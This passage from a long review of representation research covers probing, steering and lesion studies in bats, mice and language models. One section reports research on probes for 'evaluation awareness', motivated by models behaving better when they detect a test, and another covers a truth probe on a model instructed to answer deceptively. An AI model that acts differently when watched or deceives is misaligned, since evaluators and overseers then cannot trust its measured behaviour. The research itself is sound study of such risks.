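Their intervention changed the activity directly. To steer the model towards a relation r, they added a multiple of its direction v_r to the activity h at the last token,

h′ = h + αv_r,

and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials each for "above", "below" and "left", in 79 for "right", in 62 for "in front" and in only 5 for "behind". The overall rate was 74.3%.

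Changing the direction changed what the model did, which is evidence that no probe can give, but it doesn't settle what the direction represents. Tehenan and colleagues made the change just before the model answered and counted a success when the answer contained the right word. A direction that only made the word "above" more likely would pass the same test. A more convincing test would use the direction to move the cup from above the table to below it, then ask which object would stay dry in the rain, because the correct answer would change without including a spatial word such as "above".

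### Where a map comes from and what it is about

Explaining how a map arises does not settle what it represents. The tonotopic map in auditory cortex inherits its order from the cochlea, but it is still a map of sound. Similarly, people mention neighbouring towns together because the towns share roads, weather and governments, so a model can learn about geography from the statistics of text. Karkada and colleagues likewise suggest that models develop a form of perceptual grounding from text alone, for example by arranging the names of hues in a colour wheel. In their account of the months, the time of year causally affects the word counts.

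"Statistics" and "a world model" are therefore poor alternatives to choose between. If a signal represents whatever it correlates with, even static vectors represent location to some degree. If content depends on use, static vectors represent nothing until something uses them, whereas a language model's activity could represent location if it guides the model's answers. Karkada and colleagues point to cases where models do use such shapes, including arithmetic with months and deciding when a line of text needs a break.

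The argument is convincing, but it doesn't establish whether a vector follows where a place is or which places people write about in similar terms. The two usually agree. An exception of the same kind appears in the curve of historical years, which has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss them. Time passes at a constant rate, so at those points the vectors follow the text rather than the calendar. Barbados would make a good test for places, since it lies in the west but uses largely British spelling. If a language model's activity placed it too far east, that would suggest that the probe reads associations with spelling. Barenholtz recommends tests of this general kind, in which an item's location or date conflicts with what the surrounding words suggest.

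The shape of a representation doesn't show which of these candidates it encodes, just as it didn't show whether the ten bat neurons encoded frequency or speed. In idealised form, the months are twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, and so are Bach's major chords. The distances between points are therefore the same in both circles, apart from an overall scale.

Kriegeskorte and Wei point out that neural populations with quite different tuning curves can have the same geometry, so two systems that share a shape may not work alike. When a language model and a table of word counts produce the same circle of months, their individual units may respond in unrelated ways, and we can infer little from the agreement about how the model computes with the months.

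Even the meaning of a position on the circle of weekdays can be uncertain. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examines a Llama model with 6,720 sentences that hedge between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." If a sentence gave Monday and Thursday equal odds and the activity moved halfway along the arc between them, it would land between Tuesday and Wednesday. That point could then represent either a time in the middle of the week or uncertainty between Monday and Thursday.

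## Probes, and how to test which variable they read

Most evidence that a language model's activity carries information about a place, a date or a spatial relation comes from probes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether they could extract properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from a network's layers. A good probe result, like a tuning curve, may reflect another variable that varies with the chosen one.

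### True statements about famous people

For a yes-or-no property such as truth, a linear probe turns the activity h into a score,

s = w · h + b,

and answers "true" if the score is positive. The weights w define a direction in the space of activity. Instead of fitting them, a researcher can simply subtract the average activity for false statements from the average for true ones. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) judges probes by a measure called AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

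Suppose someone trains a truth probe on 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements about people. 900 of the true statements are about famous people and 100 are about obscure ones, while 100 of the false statements are about famous people and 900 are about obscure ones. A probe that reads only fame labels every statement about a famous person true and the rest false, so it gets 900 true and 900 false statements right, or 90%. It would score 90% again on new statements collected in the same way. If half of the true and half of the false statements were about famous people, the probe would get 500 of each right, or 50%, which is chance.

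A fitted probe can rely on fame even if the activity also carries truth. Take an invented network with two units,

h₁ = t + noise of variance 1, h₂ = f + noise of variance 0.04,

where t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and f is +1 for famous and −1 for obscure. The first unit carries truth with a lot of noise, and the second carries fame with little. In the training statements, the correlation between t and f is c = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The weights that minimise the squared error are then in the ratio

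w₁ : w₂ = (1 − c² + 0.04) : (c × 1) = 0.4 : 0.8,

so fame gets twice the weight of truth. The table shows how often three probes of this network would be right if the noise is normally distributed.

| Probe | Statements like those in training | Balanced statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fame only (h₂) | 90% | 50% |
| Fitted (h₁ + 2h₂) | 92% | 59% |
| Truth only (h₁) | 84% | 84% |

If we chose among these probes by their accuracy on statements like the training ones, we would pick the fitted probe and rank the truth-only probe last. Training on balanced statements solves the problem here, because c is then zero and fame gets no weight.

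### Othello: black discs or my discs

A probe can also fail because it was trained to predict the wrong variable. In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs, and capture each other's discs by trapping them between two of their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small GPT-style network trained to produce legal Othello moves. Probes were then trained to predict from the network's activity whether each square held a black disc, a white disc or nothing. Non-linear probes did this with high accuracy, but linear probes did poorly, so the network seemed to encode the board non-linearly.

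*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports a simpler code. The network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player whose turn it is, and this representation of the board is linear.

A short calculation shows why the first probes had trouble. Let c be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let p be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is "mine" (m = +1) if its colour matches the player's, so

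m = c × p, and therefore c = m × p.

Colour is the product of m and p, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of them. If all four combinations of m and p are equally common, colour is uncorrelated with either one, so a least-squares probe gives both a weight of zero. No other weighted sum gets all four combinations right. A non-linear probe can compute the product, which is why it succeeded.

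If the researchers had tested only positions with Black to move, a linear probe for "black" would have worked, because every black disc was then "mine". With White to move, the same probe would have swapped the colours, like the fMRI decoder that made systematic errors when the frame of the grating changed.

The poor linear result was therefore evidence against only one label, and the code could still be simple. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, later trained seven language models on the game, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. This makes it less likely that the original result was peculiar to one network. But all seven could share a code that a researcher describes in the wrong terms, so their agreement doesn't show which label is right.

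### Random labels

A probe may also succeed because of its own training rather than anything the network has computed. Suppose a probe has to name the part of speech of each word. With enough weights, it could memorise that "walk" is a verb, "table" is a noun and so on, as long as it can tell the words apart.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict these labels. Because the labels have nothing to do with grammar, the probe has to learn them word by word. The difference

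selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

then shows how much of the score memorising can't explain. For example, a probe that got 97% of the real labels and 92% of the random ones would have a selectivity of only 5 points.

Hewitt and Liang applied the test to ELMo, an early network that gives a word different vectors in different sentences. Popular probes for parts of speech and for grammatical links between words were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second layer, but the second-layer probes were much more selective.

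Later work questioned the random-label control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but must keep one label in the control task, so the task doesn't resemble natural language and rewards pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested the assumption that success on random labels depends on the probe alone. When a randomly initialised network replaced the trained one, accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially for all three probing methods compared. The control score therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can tell words apart from the network's activity, and the probe is not always the cause of low selectivity.

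Random labels wouldn't expose the fame probe. If someone gave each person in the statements a random label, fame wouldn't help predict it, and a simple probe tested on many people would score about 50%. The fame probe would then have a selectivity of 40 points and would look like a good probe for truth. The control rules out memorising, but not a second variable that the network represents. Beating random labels also doesn't show that the network uses what the probe reads. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports a direction that clearly beat random labels, but removing it didn't change the model's behaviour.

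### Sensitivity to an irrelevant variable

To catch a second variable, a researcher has to name it and change it. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, calls such a variable a nuisance and gives a short argument for why accuracy can't reveal it. Let T be 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, let N be 1 for famous people and 0 for obscure ones, and compare the scores

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + ½N.

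Under s₂, true statements score 1 or 1.5 and false ones score 0 or 0.5. Every true statement still scores higher than every false one, so both scores have an AUROC of 1, even on balanced statements. Balancing revealed fame's effect on the probes in the table above because fame had enough weight to cause errors, but a smaller weight can go undetected.

Klein therefore measured how far the score moves when an edit to the text changes only the nuisance:

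sensitivity = (average change in s when only N changes) / (average gap in s between T = 1 and T = 0).

The sensitivity is 0 for s₁ and 0.5 for s₂. For the fitted probe of the invented network it is 2, so making the person famous raises the score twice as much as making the statement true.

Klein trained probes on the activity of two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with the target and the nuisance matched in 90% of the training texts, as in the fame example. The texts were restaurant reviews, short biographies and Amazon product reviews. People wrote the edits to the restaurant reviews, and a language model edited the other texts, for example by swapping pronouns and first names in a biography. Klein kept only the edits that two language-model judges both accepted. The table gives the range of sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best.

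| Target | Nuisance | Sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "I" and "my" | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

In Qwen, rewriting only what a review said about the food moved the "service" score more than halfway to the opposite verdict. Among the more accurate probes, those with a higher AUROC were less sensitive to the nuisance variable in some settings and more so in others, so accuracy did not indicate which probe to trust.

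The last two rows help explain the sensitivity. Negation is naturally more common in negative reviews (64%) than in positive ones (30%), while first-person words are about equally common in both (66% and 68%). Yet when Klein imposed the same 90% match on both nuisances, the probes relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation, so the link came from the selection of training texts rather than a natural association.

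As in the invented network, training on balanced texts removed most of the effect, but some probes of Qwen still had a sensitivity of up to 0.28 on the restaurant reviews. For these reviews, the activity directions for service and food point partly the same way, with a cosine between 0.65 and 0.83, so a probe for one picks up some of the other even when the two opinions are unrelated in the training texts. The invented network didn't have this problem because its truth and fame units were at right angles.

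If balanced training data aren't available, a researcher can choose the probe that performs best on the mismatched cases. In the fame example, these are true statements about obscure people and false ones about famous people. In the surgeon and nurse biographies, choosing this way reduced Qwen's sensitivity from 0.22 to 0.13 and lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. When the candidates included probes fitted after removing gender-associated directions, the sensitivity fell to 0.03.

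The restaurant figures are the most striking but also the least reliable, because the judges accepted only 86 of 210 edits. Some accepted edits to the product reviews were also faulty. Two other language models read a sample of the negation edits and judged 12% and 22% of them wrong, for instance because they changed the strength of the opinion. These flaws affect the sizes in the table more than the main result, since the probes ranked in much the same order whichever edits Klein used. A larger limitation is that the test covers only the nuisance variables someone has thought of. For example, a truth probe that passed the test for fame could still be reading sentence length.

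### A probe for being tested

Prompt wording is a nuisance variable that is easy to overlook. A language model that could tell it was being tested might behave better than in ordinary use, so several groups have built probes for "evaluation awareness". They take the difference between the model's average activity on prompts that announce a test and its average activity on prompts that describe ordinary use. They then score the resulting direction by how well it separates other test-like prompts from real requests. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) reported that this score rises with model size, whereas Manek (2026) reported that it falls.

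Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, suspected that the disagreement came from the prompts. He wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of describing ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained exactly the same task text. He then built a direction from each pair in four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

The correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 across pairs, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. For example, one test prompt described a supervised trial watched by an oversight team. The correlation was +0.94 when this prompt was paired with one about an agent halfway through a job, −0.02 with one about answering requests from an app, and −0.82 with one about a private chat. Four models are few for a correlation, but each pair gave a similar slope when Noël recalculated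 it on separate halves of the scoring prompts, so the differences between pairs are not just noise.

If the directions represented awareness of being tested, rewording the prompts should barely change them. Across ten models, two directions built from the same pair of prompts with different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37, or an angle of about 68°. Unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would have a cosine near zero, so the pairs do share something. It might be awareness of being tested or vocabulary common to all test announcements.

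Noël also worked out how the reliability of a comparison between models depends on the number of prompt pairs, k, and the number of blocks of scoring prompts, n:

reliability = σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_model×pair / k + σ²_model×block / n + σ²_rest / kn).

Each σ² is a part of the variance in the scores. The second is large if different pairs rank the models differently. With one pair and one block, as in current practice, the reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding scoring prompts could raise it to at most 0.021, but adding pairs could raise it to 0.54. Differences between the models themselves accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

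The scoring prompts are also flawed, because the two classes differ in wording. The 400 items came from an existing dataset in which the "test" examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the "ordinary use" examples are real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words told them apart with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choice" pointed to a test, and words such as "write" and "message" to ordinary use. Like the static-vector baseline for maps of cities, this classifier shows how much can be predicted without access to any model's activity.

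As a further check, Noël randomly reversed some of the pairs from which Manek had built his directions, so that the resulting directions had no consistent meaning. They still reached between 70% and 116% of Manek's published scores. The scores of a probe offered as a measure of awareness therefore depended largely on the phrasing of its prompts and the format of the questions.

Noël concludes only that this score can't establish whether models are aware of being tested. The reliability figures come from four models in one family. When he repeated the analysis on two other families, the values ranged from 0.012 to 0.263, still well below the 0.80 that researchers conventionally ask for. Chaudhary and colleagues' trend also remained after the one correction he could apply.

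A probe's result can also depend on which layer and token it reads. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 16 pairs of prompts and read the activity at the last token of each prompt. In five of its six models, the probe worked best in the middle or later layers. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, it separated tests from ordinary use only in the first few layers and was near chance in the rest, so for that model the researchers also averaged the score over all tokens. A reader who saw only the last-token result might have concluded that this model differed from the others in awareness, but the difference might be in where the activity carries the information.

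### Predicting the activity from the variables

Accuracy is also a poor guide to how much of a network's activity a variable accounts for. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) studied wav2vec2, a speech network with 12 layers. At the best layer for each task, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. The tasks differ in difficulty, so the higher accuracy for speakers doesn't show that speaker identity accounts for more of the network's activity.

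Shen and colleagues therefore reversed the direction of the probe. An encoding probe predicts the activity from a list of known variables y,

ĥ = By + b,

where B is a table of fitted weights. Its score is the share of the variance in the activity that the prediction misses. The researchers fit the probe with all the variables, remove one, refit it, and see how much the unexplained share rises. If two variables are correlated, removing one does little damage as long as the other can stand in for it, so the rise measures what a variable adds to the rest.

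In the invented network, truth and fame together leave 34% of the variance in activity unexplained, and removing either one raises this to 46%. The two variables therefore contribute equally to the activity, even though a probe reads fame from its unit almost without error and reads truth from its unit correctly only 84% of the time. The difference in accuracy comes from the noise, not from how strongly the network represents each variable.

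For wav2vec2, Shen and colleagues used about 230,000 short frames of speech from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Their variables described the acoustics, the speech sounds, the speaker, the grammar and the words. In the basic network, removing the speech sounds raised the unexplained share more than removing the speaker did, the opposite of what the probe accuracies suggested. In a version trained further to identify speakers, the speaker accounted for nearly everything in the top layers. Probes could still identify speech sounds there better than chance, although the sounds contributed almost nothing to predicting the activity.

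The same method helps separate grammar from vocabulary. Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe for grammar might just be recognising words. Shen and colleagues represented the words by static embeddings and found that grammatical variables still improved the prediction of activity in both wav2vec2 and BERT, a text network, though the words contributed more. The effect of grammar therefore wasn't due only to vocabulary, as those embeddings describe it.

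That last comparison needs care, because a variable described by more numbers has more chances to fit the activity. The word embeddings had 100 dimensions. When Shen and colleagues compressed them to 25, their contribution fell to about 57% of its original size, and at 10 dimensions it fell to about 29%. Comparing one variable across networks is safer than ranking variables within one network. In an encoding probe, the measured contribution of a listed variable also includes the effect of any unlisted variable that varies with it, so a researcher who listed truth but not fame would overestimate the contribution of truth.

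### Choosing a label for a loop

The circles for months and weekdays raise a more specific problem. A researcher may find a loop in the activity without knowing which cyclic variable it follows. Grande and Meilă (2026), in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, offer a method for choosing among candidates called CIRCOL. It first joins nearby points of activity and looks for loops that persist as the joining distance grows. The researcher supplies a list of candidate variables, each of which assigns every point a position on a circle, measured as a fraction of a turn. For two neighbouring points x and y, a candidate g changes by

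ω = g(y) − g(x), adjusted by whole turns to lie between −½ and ½.

Adding these steps around the loop gives the number of complete turns the candidate makes. A candidate that makes no net turn can't explain the loop. Among those that make a net turn, the method selects the one with the lowest energy, which is roughly the sum of the squared steps.

For example, Bach's twelve major chords form a circle in the order C, G, D, A and so on. If the candidate is position in the circle of fifths, each step is 1/12 of a turn. The steps add up to one turn, and the energy is 12 × (1/12)² = 1/12. If the candidate is pitch within the octave, each step up a fifth is 7/12 of a turn, which the adjustment changes to −5/12. The steps then add up to five turns backwards, and the energy is 12 × (5/12)² = 25/12. This is 25 times as much, so the method would reject pitch.

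Grande and Meilă have tested the method on recordings from mice, but not on language models. Head-direction cells fire when the animal faces a particular way, and the joint activity of many such cells forms a loop. When the candidates included the tracked head direction, the method matched it to the loop with a coefficient close to 1, meaning that one turn of the head corresponds to one turn of the loop. In a harder test, they left out the tracked direction and took seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle. Seven cells can be arranged in a ring in 360 ways, not counting rotations and reversals, and each arrangement gave one candidate. The method picked the correct one using only the neural activity. On simulated ethanol molecules, it selected two of the many possible angles of rotation around bonds to explain two loops in the data.

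The method is better at rejecting labels that go round the loop in the wrong order than at distinguishing labels that go round in the same order. In a test on an artificial circle, Grande and Meilă included a warped copy of the true angle, which followed the same order at an uneven speed and had only slightly more energy. The method chose the even version, but, as with neural maps, evenness is weak evidence for a label. Date and season would be harder still to tell apart, because both go round exactly once a year.

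## Interventions: switching off or altering a representation

Recordings and probes can show that activity carries a variable, but not that a brain or a network uses it. To test that, researchers switch off part of the system, or change its activity, and see whether behaviour changes. Riquimaroux, Gaioni and Suga (1991) silenced neurons in two of the mustached bat's cortical maps for a few hours with muscimol, a drug that imitates the inhibitory transmitter GABA.

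### Silencing the bat's maps

*Control of Biosonar Behavior by the Auditory Cortex*, Suga and Gaioni's final report on the project, describes how the bats were trained. They heard pairs of tones that stood in for the CF₂ of a call and its echo. If both tones had the same frequency, the bat had to flex its leg to avoid a shock. If the echo was 0.05 to 2.0 kHz higher, no shock followed and the correct response was to keep still. Once four bats were responding correctly more than 75% of the time at every frequency difference, the researchers applied muscimol to the DSCF area in both hemispheres.

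Another task used the frequency sweeps of call and echo. The bats had to tell trains of sounds with a steady echo delay of 4 milliseconds from trains in which the delay varied between 4 milliseconds and a value 1 to 36 milliseconds longer. The researchers silenced the FM-FM area during this task. As a control, they also silenced each area during the other task.

| Difference to detect | DSCF area silenced | FM-FM area silenced |
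|---|---|---|
| Frequency, 0.05 or 0.1 kHz | Impaired in tests up to 3.2 hours later | No effect |
| Frequency, 0.3 or 0.5 kHz | Impaired in tests up to 1.7 hours later | No effect |
| Frequency, 2.0 kHz | No effect | No effect |
| Delay, 1 or 2 ms | No effect | Impaired in tests up to 4.2 hours later |
| Delay, 4, 6 or 16 ms | No effect | Impaired in tests up to 2.2 hours later |
| Delay, 36 ms | No effect | No effect |

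Neuroscientists call this pattern a double dissociation. A drowsy or frightened bat, or one that had forgotten the training, would have failed at both tasks, so the two areas must contribute to different discriminations. Recordings alone would not have predicted such a clear separation. Fitzpatrick, Kanwal and colleagues later found that DSCF neurons' responses also depend on echo delay, yet the bats could judge delays without these neurons.

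The bats may have still detected the largest differences because these put the echo outside the silenced map's range. If the call tone was near 61 kHz, an echo 2 kHz higher lay above the DSCF area's upper limit of 62.3 kHz. A delay of 40 milliseconds is likewise far beyond the FM-FM map's limit of 18 milliseconds. But large differences are also easier to hear, and a weakened system might still detect them. The bats were impaired at a jitter of 16 milliseconds, even though this took the delay to 20 milliseconds, just past the FM-FM map's limit. A fairer test would be whether bats with a silenced DSCF area can detect a small frequency difference near 50 kHz. They should succeed if the map's range explains the results.

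### Separating frequency from speed

The experiment doesn't show whether the DSCF area represents frequency or speed, because every frequency difference in the task also corresponds to a closing speed. A difference of 0.05 kHz corresponds to 0.14 metres per second, and 0.5 kHz to 1.4 metres per second. A bat could have judged the echo's frequency, the difference between the echo and the call, or the speed of an imaginary target, and silencing the area would have disrupted whichever of these the bat used.

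An experiment that separated echo frequency from closing speed would have to vary the call as well. Suppose one group of bats learns to respond whenever the echo is at 61.00 kHz, and another whenever the closing speed is 1.98 metres per second. Both groups hear the same four pairs of tones.

| Call (kHz) | Echo (kHz) | Closing speed (m/s) | Frequency rule | Speed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60.30 | 61.00 | 1.98 | Respond | Respond |
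| 60.30 | 61.71 | 3.96 | Keep still | Keep still |
| 61.00 | 61.00 | 0.00 | Respond | Keep still |
| 61.00 | 61.71 | 1.98 | Keep still | Respond |

The two rules would always agree if the experimenter used only the lower call, but with both calls, a bat that followed the wrong rule would get half the trials wrong. To check that the second group hadn't memorised two pairs of tones, the experimenter could add a new call at 60.60 kHz, for which the correct echo is 61.30 kHz.

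The experimenter would then silence each area in turn. A bat needs the echo's frequency to work out the speed, so silencing an area that carries echo frequency should disrupt both rules. Silencing an area that carries only speed should disrupt only the speed rule. Recordings suggest that the DSCF area should show the first result and the CF/CF area the second.

Adding activity would be a more direct test than removing it. Suppose a weak current could excite the DSCF site for 61.00 kHz while a bat trained on the speed rule heard only a call. If the site signals echo frequency, the bat should respond after the 60.30 kHz call and keep still after the 61.00 kHz one. If the site signals a speed, the bat should respond the same way after either call.

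Another of the project's experiments already supports frequency as the encoded quantity. The researchers swung bats on a pendulum towards a large target, producing Doppler shifts of up to 1.34 kHz (about 3.8 metres per second). Intact bats lowered their calls enough to cancel 89% of the maximum shift. After the researchers removed the DSCF area from both sides of the brain in two bats, those bats cancelled only 54%. They also took nearly twice as long to react while the pendulum was speeding up, and their compensation varied 59% more from swing to swing.

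Doppler-shift compensation succeeds only if the echo returns at the bat's reference frequency. If a map's content depends on its use, the DSCF area therefore represents echo frequency relative to that reference, at least during compensation. But the area only refines the behaviour. Three of four bats that lost the whole auditory cortex still cancelled 30% of the shift, and Suga and Gaioni conclude that structures below the cortex are mainly responsible for the compensation.

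Another cortical region, the anterior cingulate cortex, contains a map of the call frequencies that the bat produces during compensation. Two bats that had lost this region on both sides still cancelled 88% of the shift, almost the same as intact bats. A map of the quantity that the bat adjusts is therefore evidently not needed for adjusting it, although two animals are too few to rule out a small contribution.

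### Why lesions and temporary silencing disagree

Most mammals have tonotopic maps in the auditory cortex, yet animals usually discriminate pure tones as well after researchers destroy this cortex as they did before. *Auditory Cortex Contributes to Discrimination of Pure Tones* (O'Sullivan, Weible and Wehr, 2019) reviews some 75 years of such experiments in various species. Many of the animals did have trouble with more complex sounds, such as tones that sweep up or down.

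Temporarily silencing an area can give a very different result from lesioning it. Talwar, Musial and Gerstein (2001), in *Role of Mammalian Auditory Cortex in the Perception of Elementary Sound Properties*, applied muscimol to the primary auditory cortex of rats and found that the animals could no longer even detect tones. Detection returned after a few hours, and frequency discrimination much later. Talwar and colleagues argued that animals in lesion studies had time to recover because they were usually tested days or weeks after surgery.

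The muscimol might also have spread. In a later study, one-twentieth of the dose silenced the cortex almost as completely but reduced rats' performance by only about 6%. For spread to explain the difference from lesions, however, the larger dose would probably have had to reach the midbrain or brainstem, because lesions of the auditory cortex also cause extensive degeneration in the thalamus, the cortex's main source of input, without affecting tone discrimination.

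O'Sullivan and colleagues avoided drugs and compared both methods on one task. Mice licked the left spout after a 4 kHz tone and the right spout after a 13 kHz tone. In some mice, blue light activated inhibitory neurons in the auditory cortex, which suppressed the other neurons there. In recordings from other mice, the light reduced the average response to a tone from 10.4 to 1.5 spikes per second. When the light was on during the tone, accuracy fell from 90% to 75%. Guessing on three-eighths of the suppressed trials and performing normally on the others would produce the same drop. The light had no significant effect on mice whose neurons didn't respond to it.

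In five other mice, the researchers destroyed part of the auditory cortex with an electric current and tested the animals about four hours later. Accuracy was 96.3% before the lesions and 95.7% after. The lesions covered only 57% of the auditory cortex on average, so the remaining tissue might have been enough to perform the task, but earlier studies with complete lesions had found the same result.

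Recovery time could still have explained the difference, since the light lasted only half a second. O'Sullivan and colleagues therefore suppressed the cortex for four hours and tested the mice with the light still on. Their accuracy fell from 93.4% to 76.6%, whereas injured mice performed normally after the same amount of time.

Injury itself may trigger a switch to another pathway. Alternatively, a second pathway may work all along, but the circuits that select a response don't use it as long as they receive some activity from the cortex. The long suppression would have left such activity, because the pulsed light only halved the neurons' spontaneous firing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

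This disagreement limits what we can infer from a tonotopic map. An animal may use its map while intact and still perform normally after a lesion, so poor performance during suppression doesn't show that the map is indispensable. Suppression might even have left hearing unaffected and disrupted the link between hearing a tone and choosing a spout. Neither method tests the layout, because both remove the neurons' activity along with their order. Testing the layout would require scattering the neurons while keeping their connections, as in Wilson and Bednar's thought experiment.

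The bats' results are more specific because they involve much finer differences in frequency. A shift of 0.05 kHz is less than 0.1% of a 61 kHz tone, whereas the mice's higher tone had more than three times the frequency of their lower one. But the bats in the discrimination tasks received only muscimol, so we don't know whether they would have recovered after permanent damage.

### How a language model counts characters

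In an artificial network, researchers can change one pattern of activity and leave everything else intact. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, used this to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer Anthropic, determines when to end a line in text of fixed width. The model receives text as tokens, which don't indicate how many characters they contain. It has to count the characters since the last line break, infer the line width from earlier lines, and check whether the next word fits. In their main example, the current line has 42 characters out of a maximum of 50, and the next word, "aluminum", needs ten more with its space and full stop, so the model correctly starts a new line.

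When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activity for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe could read the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in these averages. The researchers also used a dictionary of features, which are directions learned by a separate model so that only a few are active at a time. Ten features tracked the count, each within its own range, such as one active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, like the tuning curves of some biological neurons.

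Before the researchers looked at the features, they had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a mixture of position and line width. Those probes didn't lead them to this curve because they targeted the wrong variables, as the first probes for black and white discs in Othello had.

The curve lets the model compare the count with the line width. It does this in attention heads, components that determine how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. A head computes one vector from the current token and one from an earlier token, and the inner product of the two sets the strength. Suppose for simplicity that the curve is a circle, on which a count of i characters lies at the angle ai and a line width of k characters lies at ak. If the head rotates one circle by aε relative to the other, the inner product is

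cos a(k − i − ε),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the line width. With a = 2° and ε = 8, the result is 1 for 42 characters out of 50 and also for 92 out of 100, but only 0.5 for 42 out of 80. If the model stored both numbers as distances along a straight line, the inner product would be proportional to i × k. It would be 2,100 for 42 characters out of 50 and also for 30 out of 70, even though 8 characters remain in one case and 40 in the other.

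Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this. The directions for count and width had a cosine of at most about 0.25 before a head's transformation, but aligned almost perfectly at a small offset afterwards. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets can distinguish them together. Later layers represent the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

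To test whether the model uses the curve, the researchers removed the subspace that contains it. This made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break, and removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect. They then changed the count without removing it. If μ_c is the average activity at a count of c, the altered activity is

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

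They made this change in three early layers, along with a matching change at the previous token. By choosing c, they could control whether the model broke the line before "aluminum", and changing the activity within six dimensions was enough to do this.

Substituting μ_c is better evidence than removing the subspace because it tests a different prediction for each value of c. Removal would also have disrupted line breaks if the subspace had encoded the number of words in the line. But even μ_c includes whatever usually accompanies c characters, such as a typical number of words. The best reason for labelling the curve "characters" is that the model breaks lines correctly at widths from 15 to 150 characters, which requires a correct character count.

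Gurnee and colleagues also used their account to mislead the model. Some of the heads that usually look back to the previous line break also respond to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into the aluminium example, without changing the length of the line, partly shifted these heads' attention to the marker and disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Of 180 two-character strings tested, most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect mostly came from code or served as separators. This supports the proposed mechanism, because an account in which the model simply counts every character correctly would not predict which strings disrupt it.

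### What a truth probe reads and what the model uses

The count in Claude 3.5 Haiku could be decoded, and the model used it, but a probe can also draw on features that have little effect on a model's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examined a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

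The researchers broke the activity h into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each activity state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. With dᵢ for the direction of feature i and fᵢ for its strength, the probe's score is roughly

w · h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ (w · dᵢ).

They ranked the 16,384 features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe, and again by how much a tiny change in fᵢ would alter the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, although both overlaps were far larger than expected by chance.

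Tiwari and colleagues then removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the activity. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed the model's answer for 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it for up to 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6% of answers, and removing random features changed 1%. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's score much more than removing the shared ones did.

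The difference between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers chose features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of answers and probe-only features 8.5%. The groups ranked in the same order in all five repetitions with different samples, but the 27% is at the high end of the results.

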